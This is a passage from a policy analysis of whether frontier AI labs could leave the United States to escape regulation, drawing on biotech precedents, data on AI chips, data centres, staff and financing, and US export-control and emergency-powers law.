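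American states could replace missing federal funding. In 2007 they provided $250 million for this research, which became concentrated in the states that funded it. California accounted for 30 per cent of publications and Massachusetts for 12 per cent. But if Congress had made the research a crime, California could not have made it legal again. A friendly home state can therefore do much more for a lab that loses federal money than for one that faces a federal ban.

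A frontier lab that loses a government contract over a red line is in roughly the position of Harvard in 2001. It has other sources of money, and the stem cell evidence suggests that a rich institution will use them and stay in the country. But Harvard and its peers took about three years to recover, which is a long time in AI.

### German companies and genetic engineering

The evidence on companies is weaker because it consists of a few cases and the companies' public explanations. In 1981 Hoechst, one of Germany's three largest chemical companies, agreed to pay about $70 million over ten years for a new department of molecular biology at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Hoechst wanted access to American science, which was well ahead of Germany's. Germany did not yet have a genetic engineering law, so the company was not trying to escape one.

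By the end of the decade, German opposition had also become a reason to go abroad. BASF put a new biotechnology research centre in Massachusetts instead of at its base in Ludwigshafen, and complained about slow approvals and public hostility at home. The centre later helped discover Humira, an arthritis drug that became one of the best-selling medicines in history. Bayer chose Berkeley, California, to make a genetically engineered clotting factor for people with haemophilia, but it already owned a drug factory there, so German rules may not have determined its choice.

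Hoechst also tried to make genetically engineered insulin in Frankfurt, and applied for permission in 1984. Residents and the Green Party opposed the plant, and in 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that officials could not license it because no law specifically allowed genetic engineering. The federal parliament passed such a law the next year. Hoechst, which already had a factory standing in Frankfurt, chose to wait, and began production in 1998, fourteen years after it applied. By then Eli Lilly in America and Novo in Denmark had built large businesses selling the same kind of insulin.

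Germany's parliament amended the 1990 law in 1993 to make approvals faster and simpler, during a national debate about whether the country was losing industry to others. From the mid-1990s the federal government also subsidised regional clusters of biotechnology firms. The companies' decisions to invest abroad gave critics of the law good examples and probably had some influence. But scientists had also been complaining about the paperwork, and Germany was in recession, which made politicians more receptive to arguments about jobs.

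In January 2012, BASF announced a more complete move, transferring the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, near Ludwigshafen, to Raleigh, North Carolina. According to eFeedLink (2012), BASF would reduce the number of employees at Limburgerhof from 157 to 11 and close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that about 140 jobs would go, although many would move to America or to BASF's offices in Berlin and Belgium.

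Stefan Marcinowski, a BASF board member, blamed the move on a lack of acceptance among most European consumers, farmers and politicians. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) records that Peter Eckes, who ran the plant science business, blamed regulatory conditions and the social and political climate. The two explanations are hard to separate, because politicians who expect voters to dislike a crop are slow to approve it. But regulation can't fully explain the move, because BASF stopped selling its Amflora potato, which makes starch for industrial use, even though the European Union had approved it in 2010.

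BASF moved its headquarters and ended products meant only for European fields, but it left some of its scientists in Europe. In its announcement, which the campaign group GMWatch reposted, it also promised to strengthen research in Ghent and Berlin. At first it continued its applications for European approval, but a year later BASF (2013) announced that it would drop the ones for potatoes.

Germany's association of farming cooperatives called BASF's departure disastrous for European agricultural industry, according to CHEManager's *German Farm Group Regrets BASF's GMO Move To U.S* (2012). But the EU did not loosen its rules to win BASF back. In 2015 it let its members ban the growing of genetically modified crops even after European approval, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 to ease the rules for some gene-edited plants,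 but that was too long after BASF's move to be attributed to it. European governments were responding to voters who did not want genetically modified crops, so a company had very little leverage in threatening to take them away.

A frontier lab would be in a stronger position than BASF was, because far more Europeans use AI than wanted genetically modified potatoes. If the public turned against AI, the German cases suggest that labs would first start new projects elsewhere and keep existing ones running.

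### Gene therapy in Próspera

The companies that most clearly want lax rules are also the smallest. Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, with its own laws, taxes and courts. Companies there can choose to follow the regulations of one of several dozen countries or propose their own. One of them, the Texas company Minicircle, has charged about $25,000 for a gene therapy that puts new genetic instructions into a patient's cells and is intended to build muscle. The American drug regulator has not approved it.

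The zone's legal basis has been unstable from the start. Honduras's supreme court struck down an earlier version of the scheme in October 2012. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) recounts that Congress removed four of the judges two months later and passed the present version in 2013. A later Congress repealed that law in 2022, and the supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024.

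Próspera stayed open. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported that the zone was strengthening its hold on its territory despite the court's rulings, while pursuing a $10.7 billion claim against Honduras in international arbitration. That is more than a quarter of the country's annual output. In July the zone announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). The aim is a regional centre for manufacturing biological products and developing new therapies, though the headline of El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026) refers only to an intention.

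*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as still legally void in September 2026, although Honduras had rejoined the World Bank body that arbitrates disputes between investors and states. By late October, Tercera Información, a Spanish outlet hostile to the zones, reported a renewed push for them. A clinic can operate under this uncertainty because it would lose little if the government shut it down. An AI lab that put billions of dollars of chips on Roatán would be relying on a claim for compensation, which could take years and would not keep the machines running.

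Próspera also faces competition from American states. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell treatments that have completed only the first stage of human safety testing. Companies that want to sell unproven medicine may soon have less reason to go abroad.

### Embryo editing

Changing the DNA of an embryo affects every cell of the person it becomes, and that person can pass the change on to their children. Fortune (2025) reported that 70 countries either outlaw editing embryos for pregnancy or block it through limits on funding. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. US scientists can still use private money to edit embryos in the laboratory.

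Undark (2026) reported that in 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering whether to go further. Preventive is in San Francisco and has raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his husband, according to *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, a Wall Street Journal article by Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025). Long told the radio station KQED that Preventive was looking at other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. The Independent reported the same news but attributed it to the Journal, so its report adds no separate evidence. The reporting shows only that Preventive was interested in leaving.

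Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which said it would operate only in the United States. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to get past the federal bar through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments. Origin was still testing its technology in New York City when Stein (2026) reported on it in September in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

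Origin has a good reason to stay for now, because American law blocks the last step, a pregnancy, but allows the earlier research. It may also expect the law to change, and some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax the restriction. A ban on releasing an AI model would similarly leave earlier work unrestricted, so a lab could keep training and testing at home and decide whether to leave only when it had something to sell. By then the government would have much less time to respond.

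### The recombinant DNA rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Strict local rules do not always drive research away. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which involves joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria. Some scientists feared this could create new diseases. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings, and in July the city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments. A panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, spent months questioning experts on both sides. In February 1977 the council followed the panel's advice and allowed the research with conditions.

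Federal guidelines at the time applied only to federally funded work. The Cambridge law extended them to every laboratory in the city, created a local oversight committee, and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. In 1981 the council added a permit system for companies. Biogen, which was founded in Geneva, opened a laboratory in Cambridge the following year. In 2002 the Swiss company Novartis chose the city for its world research headquarters. Biotechnology companies in Cambridge still need permits, and the city now has one of the densest concentrations of them anywhere.

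The controversy drove some people out for a time. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, continued this work at Cold Spring Harbor in New York and then in California, but returned to Harvard in 1981. Genetics Institute, which Maniatis had co-founded, wanted to open in neighbouring Somerville but met such strong opposition there that it settled in Boston and later moved to Cambridge. Cambridge, with its law, was easier to deal with than Somerville, where residents were angry and there were no settled rules.

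Cambridge already had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so its success can't be credited to regulation. A town without them might have lost its laboratories under the same law. The law was also fairly easy to obey, since university scientists already had to meet most of its requirements. Berkeley passed a similar law in 1977, and Bayer still made its clotting factor there. The two cities suggest that a place with scarce talent can regulate moderately without losing much, but they provide very little evidence about a burdensome rule, such as a limit on how fast a lab may develop its models.

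### When the equipment is scarce

One group of Harvard scientists went abroad to do an experiment that Cambridge would not allow. Walter Gilbert, a co-founder of Biogen, wanted to copy the human insulin gene into bacteria. Federal guidelines required a maximum-containment laboratory for this, and Cambridge had banned such laboratories. In September 1978 Gilbert's team flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre that had one. After weeks of work they found that material from their earlier experiments had contaminated the samples, and that they had copied the rat insulin gene instead. That same month a team working with Genentech, a Californian company, announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Because this team had built the gene from chemicals, its experiment fell under much looser rules and it did not need to go abroad.

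Gilbert's team could carry its samples in a suitcase, but it needed a host to provide the one piece of equipment it could not bring. A frontier lab that moved abroad with its weights would likewise need a host's data centres, but for years rather than weeks.

The stem cell scientists had an easier time because they could replace what the government withheld. In 2004 Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced that it had made 17 new cell lines with private money, and it gave them to other researchers. An AI lab that was denied advanced chips could not make its own in the same way. An embryo-editing company is even easier to move, since it needs little more than a fertility clinic and a few skilled people. If small companies like these do leave for permissive countries, their moves will be weak evidence that a frontier lab could do the same.

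Hoechst's insulin factory is probably a better guide to what a lab with its own data centres would do under a ban. Hoechst had a strong reason to leave, plenty of money and experience of working in America, but it still waited for German law to change. Germany lost business even so, because foreign rivals grew while Hoechst waited, just as Brokat grew under the American encryption controls.

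## Measurements of what ties a lab to its country: chips, power, staff and capital

Hoechst had a factory in Frankfurt while it waited for German law to change. Most of the machinery that frontier labs use is in the United States. There are now estimates of how much of it is there, what it would cost to replace and how long building a replacement would take.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the most direct figures in *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

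Epoch works out these shares mainly from customs records. Chipmakers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the island's export records show where the chips go. Smuggling makes China's share less certain. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Even the higher number is only about 8 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by then, so smuggling hardly changes the American lead.

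*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 per cent, while Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total. According to the report, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic.

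A lab's ties to a country depend on who owns its chips as well as where they are, since a chip in Frankfurt may belong to a company in Seattle. Epoch AI calculates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A lab that wants to move beyond the US government's reach therefore needs chips that are outside the United States and not owned by a US company.

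### The largest sites and the labs that use them

New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to its computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2, which xAI built in Tennessee, second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third, at 824. The five largest planned sites are also in the United States. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

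Epoch gets many of these numbers by counting cooling equipment in satellite photographs, since nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are rougher, with about 80 per cent falling within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. New Carlisle therefore probably has between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, and Colossus 2 could easily be larger. The database is a good guide to the size of particular sites. But it covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, most of it American, so it is a poor guide to each country's share, for which the customs records are better.

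Figures for whole labs are less certain. OpenAI disclosed having 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then running worldwide. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts according to an internal memo from OpenAI, but this figure deserves some caution because OpenAI is a rival. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Google owned about five million, of which Google DeepMind probably used less than half.

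Nobody outside the labs knows how much of each lab's compute is abroad, because contracts for particular data centres are often secret. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. If labs behave like manufacturers, those that rent should find it easier to leave, but they can't take the machines with them, and Europe doesn't have enough capacity to replace them.

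### What it would take to replace one gigawatt

Suppose a lab has one gigawatt of IT capacity in America and wants the same amount abroad. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 systems draws up to about 1,200 watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. The lab would need

1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 479,000 chips.

The ratio of chips to power is similar at the Abilene site, which was running about 100,000 of these chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025. The computing power of 479,000 of these chips equals that of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

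Epoch's cost model puts a gigawatt of data center capacity at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's borrowing as $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and another $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That comes to about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, which is between the two cost figures, though the amount borrowed may differ from the actual cost.

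Building a data centre abroad hardly changes its cost, because chips and servers make up 70 to 80 per cent of the total and cost much the same everywhere. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site would cost about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, although no one had yet built one that large in the Emirates to check this against.

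The time needed to build a site varies much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100-megawatt site takes to go from final approval to its first working chips, and thought full capacity would take roughly another year.

| Country | Months to first operation | Months to full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
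| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

These are medians with wide margins, and they exclude site search and early permits. A lab replacing a gigawatt would have to build several such sites at once or accept a longer wait. The best American projects go faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months.

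Waiting for a new site could cost a lab as much as the buildings and chips. At current rental prices, a 100-megawatt site full of new Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt earns nearly $2 billion. If Washington cut a lab off on the day it announced its departure, the lab would lose about $40 billion of computing over 22 months without that gigawatt. A lab that could keep its American machines while it built the new ones would avoid this loss but pay for both sets. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a one-gigawatt American site, including wear on the chips, at about $8.5 billion. The cost of leaving therefore depends heavily on whether the home government lets the lab keep its machines during the move.

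The lab would also need other people's consent. It would have to order chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, all American companies, and join a queue. Nvidia reported $500 billion of expected orders for 2025 and 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, and the lab's $26 billion would be about a twentieth of that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures almost every leading AI chip according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), would have to make the chips. Redwood Research argues that the American government could press chip manufacturers to refuse by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Sales to some host countries would also need an American export licence. The host's planners and grid operator would have to approve the site, and lenders would have to put up the money.

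Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 its share could be about 1 per cent if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling wouldn't supply enough chips either. Redwood Research points out that smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time, while a frontier lab would need millions.

All this buys one gigawatt, which was more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so replacing either lab's whole capacity would cost at least $190 billion on Epoch's figures. OpenAI forecast more than ten gigawatts for 2027. A lab that started building replacement capacity today would need much more of it by the time it finished.

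### Renting American machines from abroad

A lab could avoid nearly all of this expense by moving its headquarters to London while still renting computers in Indiana. Customers would hardly notice, because their requests already travel over the internet.

But running a model requires loading its weights into the chips' memory, so the lab's most valuable property would still be inside American buildings that belong to American companies. Washington could order those companies to disconnect the lab, which would take days at most, and the lab would then need about three years to build replacement data centers. The threat would be about as strong as it was before the executives moved. The lab would have gained a foreign legal seat and some distance between its directors and American officials, which might matter in a dispute over the directors' duties but not in one over what the model does.

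Renting computing power in Europe from an American cloud company is only a little safer. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), a guest article by a business consultant, puts American companies' share of the European cloud market at about 70 per cent. Toma argues that a government can influence a lab by controlling just one essential input, so moving the company doesn't free it from that influence. That seems right for a lab that wants to stay at the frontier.

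A smaller reserve abroad might be enough for a strict lab that cared more about a red line than about its lead. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 200 megawatts would cost about $7.6 billion and hold nearly 100,000 chips. A lab could use them to serve some customers and continue some research, but it would soon fall behind its rivals. That would defeat the purpose of a lax lab that left because a safety rule was slowing it down. A strict lab might accept the loss, so it could leave for much less than a full replacement would cost, but it would also have much less influence over how everyone else builds AI.

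Cloud companies would also lose revenue if they were ordered to disconnect a lab. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A provider with a customer that large has good reason to lobby against any such order, and these providers are among the most powerful companies in America.

### Where researchers come from and where they stay

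American AI depends heavily on people who grew up elsewhere. When Meta announced its new superintelligence team in mid-2025, all eleven researchers it named were immigrants and seven had been born in China, the New York Times reported that November. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites an Economist analysis of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which grouped researchers by where they worked. The United States and China were well ahead of every other country.

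People who have changed country once could do it again, but so far most have stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Most of that period came before the recent changes to American visas, so the study doesn't show how researchers will respond to them.

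In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, initially for a year. Officials later said the fee did not apply to most people already in the country, such as students moving into their first job. Frontier labs can easily afford the fee for a researcher they want, but the universities and start-ups where they find many of their future staff often can't.

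Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that multinational companies responded to the sharp cut in H-1B visas in 2004 by hiring more people in their foreign offices, especially in Canada, China and India. If AI labs do the same, visa restrictions will affect where they add staff, much as pollution rules influenced where manufacturers grew.

Labs are already growing quickly in London. By June 2026 Anthropic had taken office space there for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city, and OpenAI had opened its first permanent British office (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of the year, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Property developers attribute the growth to the supply of talent. Visa policy may have helped, but a company whose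 revenue has multiplied would be opening offices abroad anyway.

A lab can have its headquarters in London without being under British control. Google DeepMind has been based there since its founders started it in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014, and its researchers depend on Google's money and chips.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

The best evidence that a lab's staff can leave together comes from OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

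The OpenAI employees' threat to join Microsoft was credible because almost nothing would have had to move. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers, had rights to use its technology, and had offices in San Francisco. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees on work visas would have needed Microsoft to file new paperwork, but they could have stayed in the country. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

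A threat to go to Paris would have been much harder to carry out. Foreign employees would need permission to work in France, and some would lose their place in the long queue for American permanent residence. Spouses would need jobs, and children would need schools. The move would also be worthwhile only if an employer in Paris had enough chips, and no European company has anything like Microsoft's supply. We also don't know how many of the signatories would have gone to Microsoft, since some may have signed because everyone around them was signing.

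The episode counts against the view that mobile staff protect safety commitments, because OpenAI's employees used their leverage against a nonprofit board whose job was to put the company's mission before its profits. But in another dispute they might use it to defend a red line.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Some companies that own the computers labs use also own stakes in the labs. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, in stages. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. A lab that fell out with one of these companies could lose both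 an investor and part of its computing power.

The $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's TPU chips shows how much financial support suppliers can give. A company created for the deal, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, will cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent.

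Financing that $24 billion at the higher rate would cost Anthropic up to $660 million more a year. That probably overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Anthropic could still afford it, as its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The harder problem for a lab leaving against the US government's wishes would be finding another company as large as Broadcom or Google willing to make such a promise.

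The leases don't require Anthropic to stay in America. It could pay the rent from London, but it would owe that rent even if it could no longer use the machines. At Lake Mariner in New York State, an intermediary called Fluidstack rents the buildings for ten years, with options to extend, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

Private money for AI also goes overwhelmingly to American companies. They received about 79 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2025, according to Crunchbase, which tracks start-up investment. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that on a broader measure the United States attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment that year and China $12.4 billion. Toma puts the American total at nearly ten times the European Union's.

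These figures show where the companies are, but their investors may be elsewhere. Singapore's and Qatar's state funds have invested in Anthropic, and an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI. Investors like these might well stay invested in a lab that moved abroad, and some would probably welcome it to their own country.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the American public on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

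The listing makes a secret departure nearly impossible. A listed company has to tell investors about anything that would significantly affect its share price, as a plan to move a frontier lab abroad certainly would. The price would probably start falling long before the move, especially if investors thought the US government would resist. Employees who hold shares would lose money too, which might make them less willing to support a fight with the government.

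However, ordinary shareholders could do little except sell if Anthropic's founders and the trust that elects a majority of its board agreed to move the company to another country. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors. The trustees are not allowed to own company stock directly. The same arrangement would let the company keep a costly red line even if ordinary shareholders wanted to drop it.

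A company listed in the United States can also have its legal seat elsewhere. Spotify, for example, trades in New York but has its seat in Luxembourg. Anthropic could try to put itself under a foreign parent company, but if its existing shareholders ended up with at least 80 per cent of the new parent, American tax law would generally treat that parent as American.

If all $81 billion from the sale went to the company, it would pay for about two gigawatts of data centres at Epoch's prices, in any country that would allow them. The listing therefore makes it easier for Anthropic to afford capacity abroad, but it also ties the company more closely to American investors. On balance, it probably binds Anthropic more closely to the United States, because the company needs much more than two gigawatts and will have to go back to the same investors to fund the rest.

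### How fast each tie could loosen

Staff could move fastest. A lab with an office in London could transfer a few hundred willing people there within months, subject to British visas, though moving most of the company would take longer and many would refuse. Money could move next fastest. A friendly state fund could invest several billion dollars within a year, but the lab would need longer to get out of its five-year chip leases and stop relying on American suppliers' guarantees.

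Data centres take three to four and a half years to build even when the host country is helpful, and the main alternatives to the United States all have problems. In the Gulf, the Emirates build slightly faster than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that, before allowing for the war between the United States and Iran, a site there would be worth about 3.5 per cent more over its life than an American one. A short war would leave the site worth 1.7 per cent less than an American one, and a long war 7.8 per cent less. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, and one estimate put the increase in the price of war insurance in the region at nineteen-fold.

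Europe is safer but builds more slowly. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for very large AI computing centres, and OpenAI received its first chips at Abilene. A year later, Abilene had been running for months, but no one had begun building under the European plan. France has prepared sites for large AI data centres, which should help, but its gigawatt-scale projects will at best match what American companies built years earlier.

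South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation by mid-2026, and more than half of its recent grid upgrades have run late. India has cheap labour but is slow to build power lines. If it cut a year from its building times, it would overtake the United States in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, so this tie could loosen faster than it has so far.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, which leaves nearly 70 per cent for the United States. American companies will also own or operate many of the foreign sites, including OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi, so the US government will have some leverage over those sites too.

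Chip supply will probably be the last tie to loosen. A lab with a friendly host country, loyal staff and plenty of money would still depend on American chip designs and a Taiwanese factory, and a country would need many years to replace either, if it could at all.

California has a much weaker hold on labs than the federal government does. None of the large sites in Epoch's November ranking, running or planned, is in California. A lab that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin could keep the same chips, landlords and shareholders. It would have to persuade its staff to move, and those who refused could find work at a rival lab in San Francisco.

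## Legal powers to stop a lab from leaving

The federal government can also use the law to keep a lab's property in the country. In February 2026 Woodruff, writing for Redwood Research, argued that the government could easily block a frontier lab's departure and probably would. Two disputes later that year bear on this claim. In April China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. In June the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law, although Anthropic wasn't trying to leave the country.

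### The argument that Washington would block a move

Woodruff starts with the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and knowledge that have both civil and military uses, including AI chips. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, so a lab that shipped its own machines to Toronto would be exporting them. The president can tighten these rules without asking Congress.

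The other main power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab moving abroad would have to deal with foreign landlords, banks and officials, so the president could use IEEPA to stop the move even if no chips left America. Executives who broke either law could go to prison.

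Banks, cloud companies and shippers that helped the lab would face penalties too. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would not risk losing that business, so Woodruff expects a lab that left illegally to struggle even to pay its staff.

Woodruff thinks a president would use these powers, because a frontier lab's departure would be a national shock, as if Lockheed Martin had announced that it was moving to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and the government has bought a tenth of Intel to support chipmaking at home. Moving to an allied country might not help a lab, because the US government has pressed foreign banks to reveal Americans' accounts and threatened allies to make them enforce its chip controls against China. This evidence is indirect, since no frontier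 lab has tried to leave, but it fairly consistently suggests that the government would block a move.

Woodruff adds that the government would find it much easier to block a departure than to nationalise a lab. A president can't seize a company without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. The government could therefore stop a lab from leaving well before it could take the lab over.

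### Chip sales, rented machines and slow departures

The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which makes it harder to believe that it would stop an American lab from taking chips to France. Woodruff replies that chip sales keep the profits in America and make foreigners depend on American suppliers, and that the government can stop the sales later but would find it hard to bring back a lab that had left. The point about reversibility is good, but the one about profits is weaker, because a lab rebuilding in France would probably buy its new chips from Nvidia, which would then have a reason to lobby for the move.

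A lab that moved only its headquarters would still rent its computers from American companies, but the US government would need a legal basis for ordering those companies to cut the lab off. Export law is a weak basis because the Commerce Department had long held that letting foreigners use American computers over the internet is not an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a better one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president who had declared an emergency could probably order cloud companies to stop serving the lab.

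Woodruff's argument is least convincing for a lab that leaves gradually, by building each new data centre abroad as its old chips wear out. Woodruff expects a backlash against this too, but no single step would look like a departure, and American companies are already building large sites in the Gulf with the US government's approval.

Staff are the hardest part of a lab to keep in the country by law. The US government has no general power to stop its citizens from leaving, and it did not object when former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French lab Mistral. But export law can restrict what people do with their knowledge abroad, as it did for American encryption engineers in the 1990s.

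### Model weights and the exemption for information

Woodruff wrote that it would be illegal for a lab to take its intellectual property abroad, but for model weights that was too strong in February 2026. The Biden administration had put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Lawyers disagree about whether it did. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as unenforced. In practice, a lab could probably have copied its weights to a server in London that winter without a licence. Woodruff's broader point still holds, because the Commerce Department can impose a new control very quickly.

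IEEPA has a gap that Woodruff doesn't discuss. A 1988 law called the Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict the export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly and in any format. Congress's examples include books, films and compact discs. A lab could argue that model weights, which are a file of numbers, are also informational materials, so an emergency order can't stop it from sending them abroad.

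In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, largely because the law exempts videos and other information, which the app carries. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it. The exemption can therefore block a president who acts alone under IEEPA, but Congress can pass a new law that overrides it.

A lab would have a harder time claiming the exemption than TikTok did, because people don't read model weights the way they watch videos. The exemption also excludes some exports that export-control law restricts for national security reasons. This exclusion refers to a 1979 statute that Congress has since mostly repealed, so how far it still applies is debatable. If it does apply, the Commerce Department could remove weights from the exemption by adding them to its control list.

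The exemption would not cover chips, leases or bank accounts, so a lab that won in court might be free to send its weights to another country but unable to pay for the machines to run them there. Woodruff is probably right about IEEPA's power over money and contracts, but for weights the government would do better to rely on export law.

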